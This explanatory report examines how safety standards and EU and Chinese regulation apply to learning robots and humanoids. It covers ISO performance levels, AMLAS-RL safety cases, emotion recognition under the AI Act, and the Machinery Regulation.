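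Existing safety standards don't fully cover balancing robots in factories. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a proposal for a new standard, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industry, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on ISO 25785-1 and hope to publish it around May 2028. They found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, so the standard will cover any robot that could fall over when it loses power, however many arms and legs it has.

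The new standard will still leave out many encounters with the public. ISO limits the draft to workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access, and excludes robots whose travel an operator controls entirely. The draft wouldn't have covered the humanoid that kicked a girl at the museum in Xiangyang, because it was in a public place. It would also have been excluded if its operator was steering it the whole time.

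### What performance level d requires

ISO 13849-1 applies to individual safety functions, such as stopping an arm when someone comes too close. It rates each function from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). According to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, level d corresponds to a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH_D) of at least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶.

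Engineers often reach level d with two channels, arranged so that no single fault can disable the safety function. For example, if two cameras each have their own computer and either computer can stop the arm, the safety function still works if one lens cracks. A single channel can also qualify if the machine tests it often enough and its components are reliable.

The machine also needs *diagnostics*, automatic tests that find faults before they cause harm. Suppose a camera channel fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If diagnostics catch 90% of these failures in time, the rate of undetected failures falls to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A test can easily find a frozen image, because the picture stops changing. A network's failure to detect a crouching worker is much harder to find, because the camera, cable and computer are all working normally.

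The standard has a 100-point checklist for *common causes* of failure, which can disable both channels at once. A design needs at least 65 points to pass and earns them for measures such as separate wiring and protection against electrical interference. It can pass without using a different technology in each channel, so a design with two cameras could pass even if their networks missed the same people.

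A *systematic fault* happens every time the same conditions occur. Programming errors are systematic, and so is a detector's failure to recognize people in hooded coats when nobody in its training photographs wore one. Engineers can't reduce such faults by buying more reliable parts, so the standard requires a disciplined process of specification, review and testing. This process suits a program that compares a distance with a threshold, because a reviewer can check each line against the specification. But a neural network has no lines of code that define a person, and nobody can write a complete specification of what people look like to a camera.

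### Certifying the layer around the policy

Manufacturers usually leave the learned policy uncertified and certify a simpler protective function that can override it. The American manufacturer Mantis Robotics (2026) says its MR-1 is the first high-speed industrial arm certified for use without a fence. The company reports that all 47 of the arm's safety functions meet performance level d and that the testing firm SGS Fimko issued the certificate.

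The arm slows down according to the measured distance to nearby objects. A function like this can stop an arm for a person, a trolley or a chair without software having to tell them apart. In its press release, the company credits "Physical AI" in general terms but doesn't establish that a learned model performs any of the certified functions. The release contains no test results or injury data.

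This approach lets a developer retrain the policy every month without proving anything about the new network, provided that the arm's speed, reach and braking stay within the certified limits. The safety argument depends on a few parts that engineers understand well.

The policy can still affect the risk if the protective function relies on perception. Suppose a camera-based function fails once in every ten million times it has to stop the arm. A policy that needs stopping once an hour then produces 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, while one that needs stopping 30 times an hour produces 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the limit for level d. A policy trained with a safety shield may well need frequent stops, because it can come to depend on the shield. A developer who retrains the policy should therefore at least measure how often the protective function has to act.

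The certificate does not cover harms such as fright, failure to help and scalds from spilled drinks, however well the function works. To address them, a developer has to argue that the learned part itself is good enough.

### Arguing that a learned part is safe

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, sets out a method for making this kind of argument. Developers use it to build a safety case, which links a claim about a stated use to the evidence for it. They do this in six stages while developing the system: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the learned component, specifying the data, training the model, verifying it, and testing it in the complete system. If a stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one.

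SACE, York's companion method to AMLAS, covers the whole autonomous system, including what it should do when it leaves the conditions it was built for. AMLAS was written for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

The main difference is that AMLAS-RL judges whole sequences of actions. A developer can check a photograph's label against the right answer, but whether a movement is safe may depend on the movements that follow. Developers write plans for training and testing instead of using fixed datasets. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see, so they can't tune the policy to the final test. The simulator also has to meet standards for data, so one that contains only standing adults would be incomplete for a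 care home.

#### A delivery vehicle that fails near an obstacle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, spend little time in eight unsafe zones and avoid one obstacle. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team ran 500 with random starting positions and 250 that started 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle.

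| Measure | Requirement | Developers' trials | Random verification trials | Trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Collided with the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy met every requirement on average but missed two when it started near the obstacle. The team concluded that the developers should revise their plans. This result is a good reason to test difficult situations separately, because a robot that is safe on average may be unsafe whenever someone stands close to it.

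The example also shows how easily a safety case can claim too much. With 1,000 trials and a result of 60.2%, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 63%, so the trials don't establish that it is at least 60%. The written requirement for unsafe zones says that the vehicle will not stay in one for longer than 20 steps, but the team tested the average over all missions. An average of 15.5 steps is compatible with many missions far above 20. (The published formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and colliding, so that, read literally, they require a collision rate of at least 60%. The results make clear that this is a slip.)

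The vehicle had no people around it, and Imrie and colleagues assumed that the simulator captured its environment perfectly. AMLAS-RL is a sensible procedure for collecting evidence, but they haven't yet used it to show that a real robot is safe. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

### A safety case for an arm that responds to emotion

An arm at Montclair State University hands over parts and adjusts its movements to the worker's face and voice. A cautious developer of a similar arm might claim that it is acceptably safe for handing listed parts to one trained adult at a fixed bench.

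Much of the system's safety comes from its operating limits. Only one person may enter the marked area, the lighting stays within a tested range, and the parts are blunt and cold. The developer freezes the policy before delivery, so it no longer learns from the worker. An emotion label can slow the arm down but can't make it faster or bring it closer to the worker.

| Misreading | Possible harm | Main safeguard | Missing evidence |
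|---|---|---|---|
| The software places the wrist 10 cm from its true position | The arm hits the hand | Certified distance sensor and a limit on the arm's energy | Stopping tests with many different workers, including sudden movements |
| The worker reaches past the arm and the software detects an offer | The gripper closes on a finger | Low grip force | The rate of mistaken grasps over thousands of ordinary movements |
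| The software labels fear as "neutral" | The arm stays at full speed near a frightened worker | A full speed that is safe near anyone | Whether the labels match what workers at this bench feel |
| The software identifies a blade as a blunt part | The arm presents a sharp edge | Fixed trays that hold only listed parts | How often workers put the wrong object in a tray |
| The training software scored frozen, frightened people as calm | The policy prefers movements that frighten people | Training with feedback that people volunteered | A comparison of the finished policy with people's own reports |

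A developer could support the claims about the distance sensor and the energy limit today, because laboratories know how to measure stopping distances and contact forces. Supporting the activity claim requires far more data than the 30 trials of unrelated movements in which Sun and colleagues tested their offer detector.

The emotion claim is the weakest, because no instrument measures fear. The developer can avoid relying on it by arguing that the arm is physically safe even when every emotion label is wrong. But then the emotion software contributes nothing to physical safety, and the developer still has no evidence that it makes workers less afraid. A trial comparing the arm with an identical one that ignores emotion would provide some evidence.

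Monitoring after delivery could fill some of the gaps. The developer could record how often the protective function stops the arm, how often workers press the stop button and how often they pull a hand away. If stops rise from two an hour to six after someone changes the lighting, the arm should go back to a slower mode until an engineer finds out why.

Monitoring can't quickly prove that serious failures are rare, though. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, a developer would need about three million hours without one. A thousand arms, each running 2,000 hours a year, would take 18 months to reach that total, and a significant change to the policy or the camera software would restart the count. Even if Agility's humanoids had never injured anyone in their 65,000 hours, that record would only support a limit of about 46 dangerous failures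 per million hours.

### What European law requires

#### Emotion recognition at work

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025. In guidelines from the same month, the European Commission interpreted the safety exception as covering only the protection of life and health.

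An arm that reads a worker's face to improve their mood would probably break this rule. The manufacturer could instead say that the arm detects fear to prevent injuries, since the law makes an exception for emotion software that serves safety. But the strongest safety case for the arm assumes that this software may be wrong all the time. If the manufacturer relies on it to prevent injuries, the software becomes part of a safety function and has to meet requirements that no emotion recogniser has been shown to meet.

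Care home residents are not at work, so the ban presumably doesn't protect them, but the nurses around them are at work. A companion robot would need to read residents' faces without inferring the emotions of staff, so it would have to tell residents and staff apart.

#### Duties that start in 2027

Annex III of the AI Act classes any emotion recognition that is not banned as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, and use data that represent the people the system will be used on. A recogniser tested only on young adults would be hard to justify in a care home. If a system keeps learning, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. This requirement fits a robot that rewards itself based on its own mistaken labels.

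The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes inferring *intentions* from biometric data. Software that uses a worker's movements to predict when they will hand over a part might therefore count as high-risk, although the act's introductory text excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures. The act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace mentions only emotions, not intentions.

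*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Some duties kept their original date of 2 August 2026, including the AI Act's transparency rules, which require anyone using an emotion recogniser to tell the people exposed to it.

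Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI that is a safety component of a machine. Lawmakers moved machines that contain AI to a "sectoral approach" to simplify the rules, according to their statement quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The table in Cooley's summary still lists machinery under August 2028, but that date applies to a group of products that no longer includes machinery. An emotion recogniser inside a robot may still be high-risk under Annex III, because that classification depends on what the software does rather than on the product that contains it.

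#### Safety functions that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if the manufacturer follows every published standard.

The regulation's term "self-evolving" is open to interpretation. It clearly covers a safety shield that keeps learning once installed in a factory. It may or may not cover a network that stopped learning before delivery, since machine learning produced the network's behaviour but that behaviour no longer evolves. Designers usually avoid the question by keeping learned software out of the safety function.

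Other parts of the regulation apply even when the safety function is simple. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. Such records would have helped to explain several of the injuries involving humanoid robots in China, for which nobody published a log.

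The regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent the psychological stress that people may experience from working with a machine. Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021) had complained in *Do you feel safe with your robot?* that safety standards tend to overlook people's sense of safety. Manufacturers now have a legal duty to address this stress, but no agreed way to measure whether they have met it.

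An experiment by Akalin and colleagues shows why it is hard to choose a measure of how safe people feel. Twenty-seven young adults played a quiz with a robot that behaved in ways meant to cause discomfort, distrust or a loss of control. Participants felt less safe when they felt less comfortable, less trusting or less in control, but brief unpredictable movements had no measurable effect. Signals from the body predicted their ratings better than their faces did, so a manufacturer that monitored stress only by camera could miss some of it. The results also may not apply to factory workers or care-home residents.

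Cooley notes that the European Commission still has to add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, a manufacturer can't know exactly what an assessor will require of a learned safety function.

### Do the rules fit these robots?

Industry groups mostly want clearer standards. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use of humanoids, along with cost and the lack of a strong business case. Mantis calls safety the bottleneck for AI robots, but it sells a safety technology and has an interest in saying so.

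The engineering association IEEE (2025) concludes that the current standards framework was not designed for humanoids, because most standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable without power. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies were about physical safety, so standards writers have less research to draw on about distress and about robots failing to help when needed.

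China may become the first country with binding rules on how humanoid robots affect people's feelings. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry invited comments on a plan for a mandatory ethics standard, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The standard would forbid robots from encouraging emotional dependence and require explicit consent before intimate contact. The Russian news site 72news.ru reports that it is one of nine planned standards, each with 18 months for development.

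The ban on encouraging dependence is directly relevant to robots that learn from smiles or from the time people spend with them, because such a robot may learn to make people depend on it. But the ministry would need a test that distinguishes dependence from ordinary enjoyment.

The proposal would also let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. This is easy to check, but if a learned policy has always received an emotion label, its training didn't determine what it does without one. A developer would have to train the policy in some sessions with the label switched off, and test that the robot is at least as safe without the label as with it.
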